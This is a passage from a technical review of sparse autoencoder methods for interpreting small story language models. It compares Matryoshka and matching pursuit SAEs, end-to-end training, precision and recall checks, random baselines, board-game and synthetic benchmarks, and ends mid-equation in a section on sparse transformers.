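Two training runs of a Matryoshka SAE may find different latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a variant intended to make the latents more stable across runs. A simpler alternative to nesting is to train an ordinary SAE and keep only its most important latents. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that Matryoshka SAEs gave better reconstructions than these pruned SAEs but were less interpretable.

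The method has nevertheless spread beyond story models. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses a Matryoshka loss. The Gemma 3 models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Nesting may be unnecessary in very large dictionaries, because Peng and colleagues saw general latents return at larger sizes in ordinary SAEs. On all three hierarchies they tested (word beginnings, places and species), recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The Matryoshka loss would then be most useful for dictionaries of intermediate size, but this evidence comes only from embedding models.

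## Matching pursuit SAEs: choosing features one at a time

A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss but keeps the usual encoder, which computes every latent in a single pass. The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) instead uses an encoder that chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced the design in *From Flat to Hierarchical* and tried it on a small story model in an appendix. Mallat and Zhang published the underlying algorithm, matching pursuit, in 1993.

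### Right angles between levels

The design rests on an assumption about how models arrange related features. SAE research usually assumes that all feature directions are nearly at right angles to one another. Costa and colleagues assume instead that features form levels, from general to specific. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of feature $i$, then

$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

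They call this conditional orthogonality. Features at the same level may overlap by any amount. In the earlier example, the "female" direction would be at right angles to the directions that distinguish Lily and Sue from other female words, but those two directions could be similar to each other. The idea comes from Park and colleagues, who found that in language models, parent and child concepts tend to occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space.

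Taken literally, the condition also requires "female" to be at right angles to the specific features of unrelated parents, such as kinds of animal. Each level therefore needs its own share of the dimensions, which is demanding for a narrow story model because it has few. Costa and colleagues did not measure whether a story model meets the condition.

### How the encoder chooses

The encoder keeps a residual $r$, the part of the activation it has not yet explained, which starts as the whole activation $x$. At each step it finds the decoder direction that best matches the residual and subtracts that direction's contribution:

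$$j = \arg\max_i \; d_i \cdot r, \qquad c = d_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - c\,d_j$$

Latent $j$ gets the value $c$. If the encoder chooses the same latent again, it adds the new value to the old one. The SAE uses the decoder directions for both encoding and decoding, so it has no separate encoder weights. The number of steps sets the maximum number of active latents.

Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8):

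| Step | Match with (1, 0) | Match with (0.6, 0.8) | Choice | Residual afterwards | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | (3, 1) | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.6 | (1, 0), value 3 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8), value 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) | 0.36 |

Using both first-row matches at once would give 3 × (1, 0) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 2.08). This overshoots, with a squared error of 3.6, because the two directions overlap and the sum includes the shared part twice.

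An ordinary SAE can do better because its encoder weights can differ from its decoder directions. Here the weights (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) would give the values 2.25 and 1.25, which reconstruct the activation exactly. But with more directions than dimensions, no fixed set of weights can separate every combination of features. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. When features are either on or off, activations are noisy, and two directions partly overlap, no single weighted sum of the input can always give the correct probability that a feature is present.

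Matching pursuit doesn't find the exact answer in two steps either, because it sets the first value to 3 before choosing the second direction. The version in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) ranks matches by absolute size, so a third step could choose the first direction again, with a value of −0.48, and reduce the error to 0.13. Orthogonal matching pursuit, an older related method, recalculates all the chosen values after every step and would give the exact answer here.

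### Why the error can't rise

If the chosen direction has length 1, subtracting $c\,d_j$ removes everything the residual had along that direction. The new residual $r'$ is therefore at right angles to $d_j$, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\lVert r \rVert^2 = \lVert r' \rVert^2 + c^2$$

Each step lowers the squared error by $c^2$, or leaves it unchanged if nothing in the dictionary matches. In the example, the squared error falls by 3² = 9 and then by 0.8² = 0.64. For a direction of length $s$, the drop is $(2 - s^2)c^2$, so directions shorter than 1 never increase the error either.

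The guarantee holds for any dictionary, even a random one, so it gives no reason to think that the latents match the model's features. It is still useful for varying the number of active latents after training.

### The synthetic tree

Costa and colleagues first tested the design on known features, adapting the synthetic test used for Matryoshka SAEs. Their tree had 11 parents, three of which had three children each. A parent's children never occurred together, so each activation contained only one or two features. They added a controlled overlap between features with the same parent.

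When sibling features did not overlap, the ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs merged child features with their parents. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this, but it introduced negative overlaps between siblings that the true features did not have. MP-SAE recovered every direction, both in this case and when the cosine similarity between siblings was 0.3. At 0.6 it only partly recovered the overlaps. At 0.9 every method did badly, and MP-SAE kept the levels separate but did not preserve the similarity within them.

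The team concluded that existing SAEs can't faithfully capture this kind of structure, even when their training encourages a hierarchy. The evidence is thin for such a general claim. The data satisfied MP-SAE's central assumption at low overlap, and there were as many dimensions as features, so the features did not have to share them. MP-SAE could also keep adding features until almost no error remained, while the other SAEs had to match the true average of 1.36 active features.

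### The TinyStories experiments

Most of the paper's evidence from real models comes from image models such as CLIP, where MP-SAE reconstructed activations better than the alternatives at the same L0. In the appendix, Costa and colleagues test whether the same patterns appear in a language model, using a 4-layer TinyStories model with about a million parameters. They took activations from the residual stream after the second layer and trained an ordinary SAE, a TopK SAE and an MP-SAE for about 40,000 steps of 5,000 tokens each, or about 200 million tokens. Each SAE had a dictionary four times the width of the model and an L0 of 100.

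The paper cites TinyStories-1M as its model, although that model has 8 layers, not four, and it doesn't give the model's width. The number of parameters in a standard transformer layer is about 12 times the square of its width, so a four-layer model with a million parameters can be at most about 144 wide. The dictionaries would then have had fewer than 600 latents, and with 100 active on every token, at least one in six would have been active at a time. In the SAE that Anders labelled, about one in 1,100 was active. A reader would have trouble explaining even one token with 100 active latents, so this setup is a poor test of whether MP-SAE gives readable features.

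The first experiment varied how many latents the trained SAEs could use by keeping only the largest $k$ for each activation. The team then divided the squared error by the activation's squared length. The ordinary SAE improved smoothly until $k$ reached the training value of 100, then levelled off. TopK also improved up to 100, but its error then rose sharply because the extra latents overlapped with those already in use, much like the overshoot in the example. MP-SAE continued to improve past 100.

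This flexibility appeared only after enough training. At early checkpoints, MP-SAE's error levelled off like that of the ordinary SAE. This is consistent with the guarantee, which rules out a rise in error but doesn't ensure that the error keeps falling by a useful amount. Gao and colleagues had obtained similar flexibility from TopK by training with several values of $k$ at once, but the appendix does not include that version.

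The second experiment measured how much the directions overlap, using the Babel score. For a group of $r$ directions and one direction outside it, add up the absolute cosine similarities between the outsider and each member. The Babel score is the largest such sum in the dictionary:

$$\mu(r) = \max_{|S| = r} \; \max_{j \notin S} \; \sum_{i \in S} \lvert d_i \cdot d_j \rvert$$

For the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the score for groups of two is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. A low score means no direction is close to a combination of a few others.

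MP-SAE's full dictionary scored higher than those of the other two SAEs, which means its directions overlapped more, but the latents it used together on a given token scored lower. The ordinary and TopK SAEs showed the opposite pattern. Costa and colleagues had found the same pattern for MP-SAE in image models and took it as a sign of conditional orthogonality.

However, much of this result follows from the algorithm. After the encoder chooses a direction, the residual is at right angles to it. If a second direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the first, the residual's projection onto it is at most $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}$, or 44%, of the residual's length, so the encoder will usually choose a less similar direction instead. It would tend not to choose similar directions together even if the story model had no hierarchy.

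The third measure, effective rank, describes how varied the combinations of active latents are. To calculate it, take a matrix of how strongly each pair of latents fires together, scale its eigenvalues to add up to 1, and take the exponential of their entropy. Two equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 2, and eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. As the number of latents in use grew, MP-SAE's effective rank rose to a peak and then fell. The ordinary SAE's declined and then levelled off, and TopK's declined slowly until it dropped sharply past 100 latents.

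In image models, MP-SAE's effective rank had kept rising, which the team took to mean that it was discovering more structure. The TinyStories result supports this interpretation only up to the peak in effective rank. After that, the encoder increasingly reuses the same combinations, possibly because it runs out of new ones in a dictionary of a few hundred latents.

These measurements don't show what the latents respond to. Costa and colleagues did not name or score any story features, and they left Matryoshka SAEs out of the TinyStories comparison. It is therefore unknown whether an MP-SAE would have a female-words latent that fires on "Lily". Training one on tinymodel and comparing it with Nabeshima's reference SAEs would answer this. However, the order in which the encoder picks latents would not show how general each one is, because it picks the strongest match first, and that may be the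 specific feature.

### Better reconstruction, worse latents

Tests on larger models suggest that the general latent would miss "Lily". In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) compared MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens. The MP-SAEs explained the most variance at the same L0, but they had much more absorption than either alternative, and their latents were worse at detecting known properties of text across over 140 datasets. Training an MP-SAE took up to about a day, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE, because every step takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. Chanin called the work "not a rigorous analysis", but Cao and colleagues found the same pattern on GPT-2 small, where the MP-SAE reconstructed activations best but did worse than TopK on absorption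 and had the least interpretable latents.

Chanin suspected that the more flexible encoder makes absorption easier, and the female-words example shows how it could. If the dictionary contains the "female" direction and the merged Lily direction, the match at "Lily" is 1 for the general latent and 1.41 for the merged one. The encoder selects the merged latent, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, so the general latent never fires. An ordinary SAE has to learn encoder weights that keep the general latent inactive, while matching pursuit keeps it inactive automatically. The merged direction also saves a step, just as it frees a place under TopK.

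This incentive was weaker in the synthetic tree, where the strengths of parent and child varied independently. A single merged direction could rarely fit both, but matching pursuit could always fit them in two steps with a clean direction for each.

Superposition causes a further problem, which the tree could not reveal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included MP-SAEs in their synthetic benchmark and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the true features overlapped more and the other SAEs explained less of the variance. MP-SAEs explained more, because they used accidental overlaps between features to reduce the reconstruction error, but their latents matched the true features less well. A story model's features may well overlap in the same way, so a low reconstruction error on such a model would be weak evidence that an MP-SAE's latents match its features.

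Choosing latents in several steps is not necessarily the cause. Vafaii and colleagues built an SAE that repeatedly adjusts all its latents together, and also changed how it learns its directions. On Gemma 2 2B, its single latents detected concepts better than those of the ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs they tested. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) applied a learned transformation to the activation, then scored all the directions at once, as in the first step of matching pursuit. This single-pass method also beat standard SAEs on SAEBench's concept-detection tests.

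### Later designs and the stories

The closest later test to the story models used their text but a different model. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, ran TinyStories through Qwen3-4B, a general language model with about four billion parameters, and trained SAEs with 32 active latents on one layer. TopK and MP-SAE both explained 99.9% of the variance, but replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.100 for TopK and 0.041 for MP-SAE. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely large values in the activations, which matching pursuit can subtract first so that they don't distort the choice of smaller features. Vompa did not examine what the latents meant, so the result shows an advantage only in reconstruction.

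Another design, H-SAE, builds the hierarchy into the SAE by giving each general latent its own small SAE for special cases. The small SAE runs only when the general latent is active. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) tested H-SAE on Gemma 2 2B with Wikipedia text. It reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE, and one general latent for marriage had separate sublatents for engagement and divorce. A story model could be used to check whether H-SAE similarly learns a general latent for "female" with a sublatent for "Lily".

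## What can be checked when the true features are unknown

Researchers can't judge an SAE by reconstruction error alone. On Gemma 2 2B, matching pursuit SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error but some of the worst latents. Researchers have no list of true features for an ordinary story model, but they can measure how the SAE affects the model's predictions, compare its latents with facts about the stories, and check whether an SAE that should have learned very little scores just as well. They can also test the same methods on board games and synthetic data, where they know more about the true features.

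### Training an SAE to preserve predictions

Training an SAE to minimize squared error favors reconstructing whatever varies most in the activations, even if later layers don't use it. Suppose an activation is (3, 0.5), later layers use only the second number, and the SAE can use only one latent. Keeping the first number leaves a squared error of 0.25, while keeping the second leaves 9, so ordinary training keeps the first. If the scores of "she" and "he" are otherwise equal and the second number raises the score of "she" by 2, losing it cuts the model's probability of "she" from 88% to 50%, counting only those two words.

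Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the model's predictions instead. They put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, let the rest of the model run with its weights frozen, and compared the result with the model's normal output. Their three losses are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

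$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_i z_i + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

The local loss is the ordinary SAE loss. In the end-to-end loss, $y$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens and $\hat{y}$ is its distribution with the SAE in place. The KL divergence between them is zero when they match and grows as they differ. The model has $L$ layers, and the SAE sits at layer $l$. The third loss, "end-to-end plus downstream", also compares the activations $x^{(k)}$ in later layers with and without the SAE. None of the losses uses the true next token, so if a story model writes "the carrot and the carrot", an end-to-end SAE trained on it should reproduce that mistake.

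Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs halfway through GPT-2 small that raised the prediction loss by similar amounts:

| SAE | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needed about twice as many active latents per token as the end-to-end SAEs, and a larger dictionary or more training data did not noticeably help. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the downstream version's latents were at least as interpretable as the local SAE's.

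The team repeated part of the experiment on TinyStories-1M, in the residual stream before the fifth of its 8 layers. The model's normal loss was 2.306. The end-to-end SAEs again preserved the model's predictions better than the local ones for a given L0 and for a given number of latents in use. Most of these runs compared only the local and end-to-end losses, and the team skipped several of the analyses it did on GPT-2 small.

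Braun and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs partly capture the structure of the dataset, in ways that are not the most useful for explaining what the model computes. This could well be true for children's stories, where stock sentences supply so many of the activations. But their results show only that an ordinary SAE uses some latents for variation that has little effect on the model's predictions. Some of that variation could come from the model rather than the text, such as information that an early layer has used and later layers don't use. An end-to-end SAE may also drop a feature that matters a lot in a few stories, because the feature hardly changes the average loss.

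Preserving predictions also does not determine a unique set of features. With a purely end-to-end SAE in place, GPT-2 small's activations in later layers were far from their normal values even though its predictions were similar, so the model was computing those predictions differently. Two such SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different latents, so many dictionaries can apparently produce nearly the same output. The downstream term largely fixed both problems. Activations in later layers stayed about as close to normal as with a local SAE, and the latents were similar across seeds.

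Agreement across seeds is a useful check, but it can't identify the model's features. If "girl" and "start of the story" occur together often enough, every seed may produce the same latent combining the two. Studies also differ on how much seeds agree. Braun and colleagues found that local SAEs learned similar latents from different seeds, but *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which the latents differed but together spanned much the same space.

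### Precision and recall

A small vocabulary makes it possible to check a label against every token in the corpus, rather than ten top examples. To test a "girls' names" latent, a researcher could list nearly every girl's name in the stories and mark each occurrence. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on a marked name, and recall is the share of marked names on which it fires. A common summary of the two is the F1 score:

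$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

As an invented example, suppose a million tokens of stories contain 20,000 girls' names, 8,000 of them "Lily", and 20,000 other female words such as "she" and "queen".

| Latent fires on | Firings | On girls' names | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All female words | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
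| Girls' names except Lily | 12,000 | 12,000 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Lily | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Precision and recall reveal the gap that absorption leaves. The latent that misses Lily has perfect precision, so its top examples would all fit the label, but its recall is only 0.60. Searching the missed names would quickly lead to the Lily latent. However, which latent looks correct depends partly on the list of words used for scoring. The latent that misses Lily also has the best F1 score because the list contains only names. If the list contained all female words, the first latent would score 1.00 on every measure, and the recall of the latent that misses Lily would fall to 0.30.

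This check is much stricter than the usual automated interpretability score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* computed its scores on 50 sequences where the latent fired and 50 random ones where it did not. A description that is far too broad can still score well on a balanced set like this. Suppose a description gives the right answer for 90% of each kind, for an accuracy of 0.90. If the latent fires in one of every 100 sequences in ordinary text, then 10,000 sequences include 100 where it fires and 9,900 where it doesn't. The description correctly picks out 90 of the 100 but also picks out 990 of the others, so only about 8% of its positive predictions are right.

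Word lists have their own errors. Daisy and Rose can be girls or flowers, and a character named Lily might be a fish. Precision and recall also depend on L0 and on how strong an activation has to be to count as firing. In synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with a higher L0 had better recall and worse precision. A more fundamental problem is that precision and recall only compare a latent with the text. A latent could match the list of girls' names perfectly while the model used some other grouping, such as "main character".

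### Plot or phrase

Names are easy to list, but a label such as "start of the story" or "moral" could refer to the plot or to the words that usually go with it. The two are hard to separate in TinyStories. Finke and colleagues counted four-word phrases and found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories, "there was a little" in 28% and "a little girl named" in 17%. In SimpleStories, the successor dataset, the most common four-word phrase was "took a deep breath", which appeared in 7% of the stories.

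Latents that respond to the words "once upon a time", to the first few positions in the text and to the introduction of a character would all fire on a list of TinyStories openings. Telling them apart requires text that contains some of these cues without the others. A mother could read "once upon a time" aloud in the middle of a story, or a story could open with "Tom woke up early". The moral latents that Anders found could be tested the same way. A latent for the moral itself should fire on a story that ends with "Tom never told a lie again", while a latent for the phrase "the moral of the story" should fire when that phrase appears in a conversation about homework.

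A latent that tracks a phrase may still describe the model correctly. Finke and colleagues trained two small one-layer models with bilinear MLPs, one on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories, and used the weights to calculate how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. Out of about 10 million pairs in the TinyStories model, the strongest was the start-of-text marker followed by "once", and "once" followed by "upon" ranked 70th. In the SimpleStories model, nearly all of the strongest pairs were two pieces of one word. The TinyStories model had therefore learned the stock opening, and an SAE latent for it would reflect something the model had learned. Story models must learn more than such phrases, since Eldan and Li gave evidence that their models write new stories instead of copying passages from the training data.

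Another experiment by Finke and colleagues bears on how much of a story's content is visible in its individual words. They trained probes to identify a story's topic, theme, style and narrative feature from the activations of SimpleStories models, combined across all the story's tokens. When they ablated the attention steps, which carry information between tokens, in their 35-million-parameter model, the probes kept 50% to 80% of their accuracy. On a model with entirely random weights, the probes kept about 40%.

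Much of each label can therefore be predicted from individual words. A latent that seems to represent pirate stories may respond only to "ship" and "treasure". The drop in accuracy without attention suggests that the trained model also combines information across the story. A latent for an event or a moral would need that combined information. But these results come from probes rather than SAE latents, and the labels described whole stories, not events within them.

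### Labels left by the prompts

The labels in that experiment came from the prompts that generated the stories. Each SimpleStories prompt specified one option from each of four lists. To find out whether the finished stories reflected these choices, Finke and colleagues gave 200 stories to GPT-4o-mini, together with the full lists, and asked it to work out which options the prompt had contained. The table compares its accuracy with random guessing, assuming that all options are equally common:

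| Label | Example | Options | Random guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | pirates | 48 | 2% | 49% |
| Theme | honesty | 63 | 2% | 22.5% |
| Style | suspenseful | 23 | 4% | 14.5% |
| Narrative feature | a moral lesson | 26 | 4% | 15.5% |

The labels clearly contain information, but a capable model given the whole story usually failed to recover the theme, style or narrative feature. Some of the errors come from overlapping options, such as the separate topics "outer space" and "space exploration". The story generator could also leave out the narrative feature, because the prompt said only "ideally" to include it. Finke and colleagues regard the figures as a lower limit on the quality of the labels, because they made no special effort to get better answers.

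Labels taken from prompts can make an accurate latent score poorly. Suppose that 1,000 of 26,000 prompts ask for a moral lesson and 700 of the resulting stories contain one. Another 5,000 stories have a moral that nobody asked for. A latent that detected morals perfectly would fire in 5,700 stories. Measured against the prompts, its recall would be 0.70 and its precision only 0.12. The labels would still be useful for a comparison, because the latent would fire in 70% of the stories with the label and 20% of those without it. The same caution applies to the requirements stored in TinyStories-Instruct, since a story can have a moral or a plot twist that its prompt didn't require.

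Each of these labels also applies to a whole story, which averages about 225 words in SimpleStories. The labels can show that a latent fires more often in stories with a moral, but not that it fires at the moral.

Probes can estimate how much an SAE should be able to find. Except in the smallest model, the probes identified the labels better than GPT-4o-mini. They had the advantage of training on about 260,000 stories, from which they could learn how the story generator usually handled each option. If a probe can predict the topic from a layer's activations but not from any small group of latents, the SAE has lost that information or spread it across many latents. The reverse inference is weaker, because the model may never use the information that a probe finds.

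### SAEs with random parts

All these scores need to be compared with those of a baseline that should do badly. *Sanity Checks* built three such baselines by training SAEs with one part held at or near random values. In the first, the decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In the second, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, and training could adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent fires.

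The team trained these SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, not on a story model. They measured how well a single latent could detect a concept such as sentiment, and how cleanly researchers could edit a fact by swapping latent values. For example, giving "Paris" some of the latent values of "Tokyo" should change the country the model names but not the language it thinks Parisians speak. The results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, were:

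| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The results in the paper's appendix support a more moderate conclusion than its summary, which says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across both models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 on concept detection and 20 of 30 on fact editing. SAEs usually beat random baselines, but often by so little that a good score alone is weak evidence of learned features. The team suggests that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Such matches are less likely in an SAE with a few hundred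 or a few thousand latents, like several of those trained on story models.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. If a latent starts in a random direction $r$ and a true feature has a direction $f$ at right angles to it, the latent can move to $0.8r + 0.6f$, which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The team calculates that a latent held near its starting point has almost no chance of aligning closely with a given feature. But it can align partly with one, and a fully trained encoder determines when it fires.

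Training the encoder appears to matter more for interpretability scores than training the decoder. With the decoder kept near random, the average score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With the encoder fixed at random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. A label describes when a latent fires, and the encoder determines that, so a trained encoder could be expected to produce latents with good labels even when the decoder is random.

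*Sanity Checks* recommends that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, use several random seeds and compare the results on each measure. Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, and an SAE for a model as small as tinymodel would need far less time. The obvious test on tinymodel would be whether an SAE with a random encoder also produces a latent with high precision and recall for girls' names.

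### SAEs on untrained models

The other way to build a control is to train a normal SAE on a language model that has learned nothing, as Heap and colleagues did with their randomised Pythia models. They offer a partial explanation for the high interpretability scores they found. Suppose the vectors entering a model are already sparse sums of word features, $x = Dz$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

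$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few entries of $z$ are active, and only the directions have changed. An SAE can therefore correctly recover features of the words from a random network, because those features are in the activations even though they don't result from training.

To separate simple word features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

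$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "Lily" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on 20 girls' names has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3. In later layers, entropy separated trained models from randomised ones, although the interpretability scores had not.

High entropy is not enough by itself. The control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector also had high entropy, because its latents fired on unrelated tokens. A latent that fires on many different tokens and has an accurate description is much stronger evidence.

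A story model would suit this comparison, provided that the random version also has random token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Trained embeddings may already place the names Lily and Sue close together, and a random network could preserve that similarity. With random embeddings, nothing in the random network would group girls' names together, so a single latent with high recall for all of them would be good evidence of something learned.

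### Stories with typos

Suresh and colleagues tested SAEs differently, by changing the text in a known way. They trained a character-level version of GPT-2 with 8 layers and 25 million parameters on TinyStories, then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each layer. Because language models wrote the stories, the team assumed that the training text contained almost no typos. They put one typo in each of a chosen share of the words, without changing any word's length.

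As the share of misspelled words rose, so did the number of different latents that fired over a story. In one of the later layers, stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more latents than clean ones. The team also defined an "energy score" that combines reconstruction error with how unusual the active latents are:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

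Here $s$ is the median error on the training text and $p_i$ is the fraction of its tokens on which latent $i$ fires. A latent that fires on half the tokens adds nothing, while one that fires once in 1,000 tokens adds 6.9 times its value. Adding typos to half the words raised the mean score from 527.9 to 568.7.

The score was useful for choosing training data. The team sorted misspelled stories by energy, trained the story model further on them, and tested it on new ones. Training on stories from the top 30% of scores gave a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the bottom 10%. The SAE had evidently captured some information about which text was unfamiliar to the model.

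Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that the model infers from the misspelled text. The experiment doesn't establish this, because an SAE trained on clean stories might need more latents to approximate any unusual activation, whether or not the model uses what those latents represent. They say their method doesn't depend on individual latents being interpretable or unique. The results therefore support the SAE as a summary of the model's normal activity but leave open whether any single latent is a feature.

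### Board games

Board games seem to offer the ground truth that stories lack, because a program can list the exact state of the board after every move. The usual subject is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the game Othello from the earlier moves alone. Linear probes can still read from its activations whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece, or holds the opponent's. With three states for each of the 64 squares, there are 192 possible board features.

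In early 2024, an SAE with 1,024 latents did poorly on this test. Probes could detect 180 of the board features accurately, but only 9 had an accurate latent. A latent counted as accurate if, at least 90% of the time, it had a higher value in a random position with the feature than in a random position without it. All nine distinguished empty squares from occupied ones, which is the easiest part of the task because it requires only checking whether someone has played there. Switching to an earlier layer and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights raised the count to 33, so the low first count was partly a result of the settings, but most board features still had no accurate latent.

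The main objection to this test is that the contents of a square may not be the unit the model works with. By a late layer, it may represent whether a move is legal, or a pattern of several neighbouring pieces. The sparsity penalty may also favor latents for combinations, as it did with the coloured shapes. A probe shows only that the information is present. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), which also studied OthelloGPT, is more favorable to SAEs. It found that they separated the features that make up a position better than probes did, since the probes mainly detected whatever helped with classification. So a complete record of the board isn't a list of the model's features, and neither is a complete list of girls' names in a story model.

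Results from board games may not carry over to language. Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage on the chess model, but the same design greatly reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B. Heap and colleagues also note that in earlier work on chess, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in a trained model than in a random one, whereas the two are hard to distinguish in large language models. They suggest that rare words in text often correspond to particular concepts, so even a random network receives sparse, meaningful inputs. A chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, has no word of its own, so a model has to compute it.

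### Invented activations

The true features are known only in synthetic data. *Sanity Checks* generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. It gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including the Matryoshka SAE, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

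Almost all the features that the SAEs found were among the most common. If the same happens in a story model, an SAE would find "Lily" and "Once upon a time" but miss most of what appears in only a few stories, even with an acceptable reconstruction error. The test is severe, with 32 features for every dimension, and its features occur independently of one another. The results are also sensitive to details of the test. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other designs recovered almost none.

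SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, is closer to a story model. It has as many dimensions as tinymodel, and most of its features are arranged in trees. Its true features are known, so the team could calculate the precision and recall of every latent. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear readout could therefore detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs, which had to find them without labels, did not isolate them as well.

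Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Every feature in it is a single direction, as SAE methods assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, because a real model may store some features in other ways. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so they had to choose those settings without known values to match.

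Known features also let researchers test the measures used to evaluate SAEs. In his audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin built a perfect SAE from SynthSAEBench's true directions and activations, along with damaged ones with random weights or shuffled decoder directions. A trustworthy measure should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last. Nobody can build a perfect SAE for an ordinary story model, because its true features are unknown.

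## A story model built with known units

If researchers knew which units a story model computes with, they could check an SAE's latents directly against those units. In October 2026, Anton Korznikov, Alexey Dontsov and Elena Tutubalina published a model designed for this purpose. Their *Sparse Transformer* is a 5-layer TinyStories model in which only eight neurons per MLP can fire on any token, so each MLP's output is a sum of eight vectors that anyone can read from the weights. They checked whether people could interpret the neurons, then tested whether an SAE could find them.

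Earlier models also had sparsity built in. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *TopK Language Models* because when an SAE trained afterwards has no latent for a concept, it is unclear whether the SAE missed the concept or the model never represented it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead sets most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The new story model keeps ordinary weights and limits how many neurons fire.

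### Eight neurons at a time

Each MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\mathrm{in}}x)\big) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} (k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

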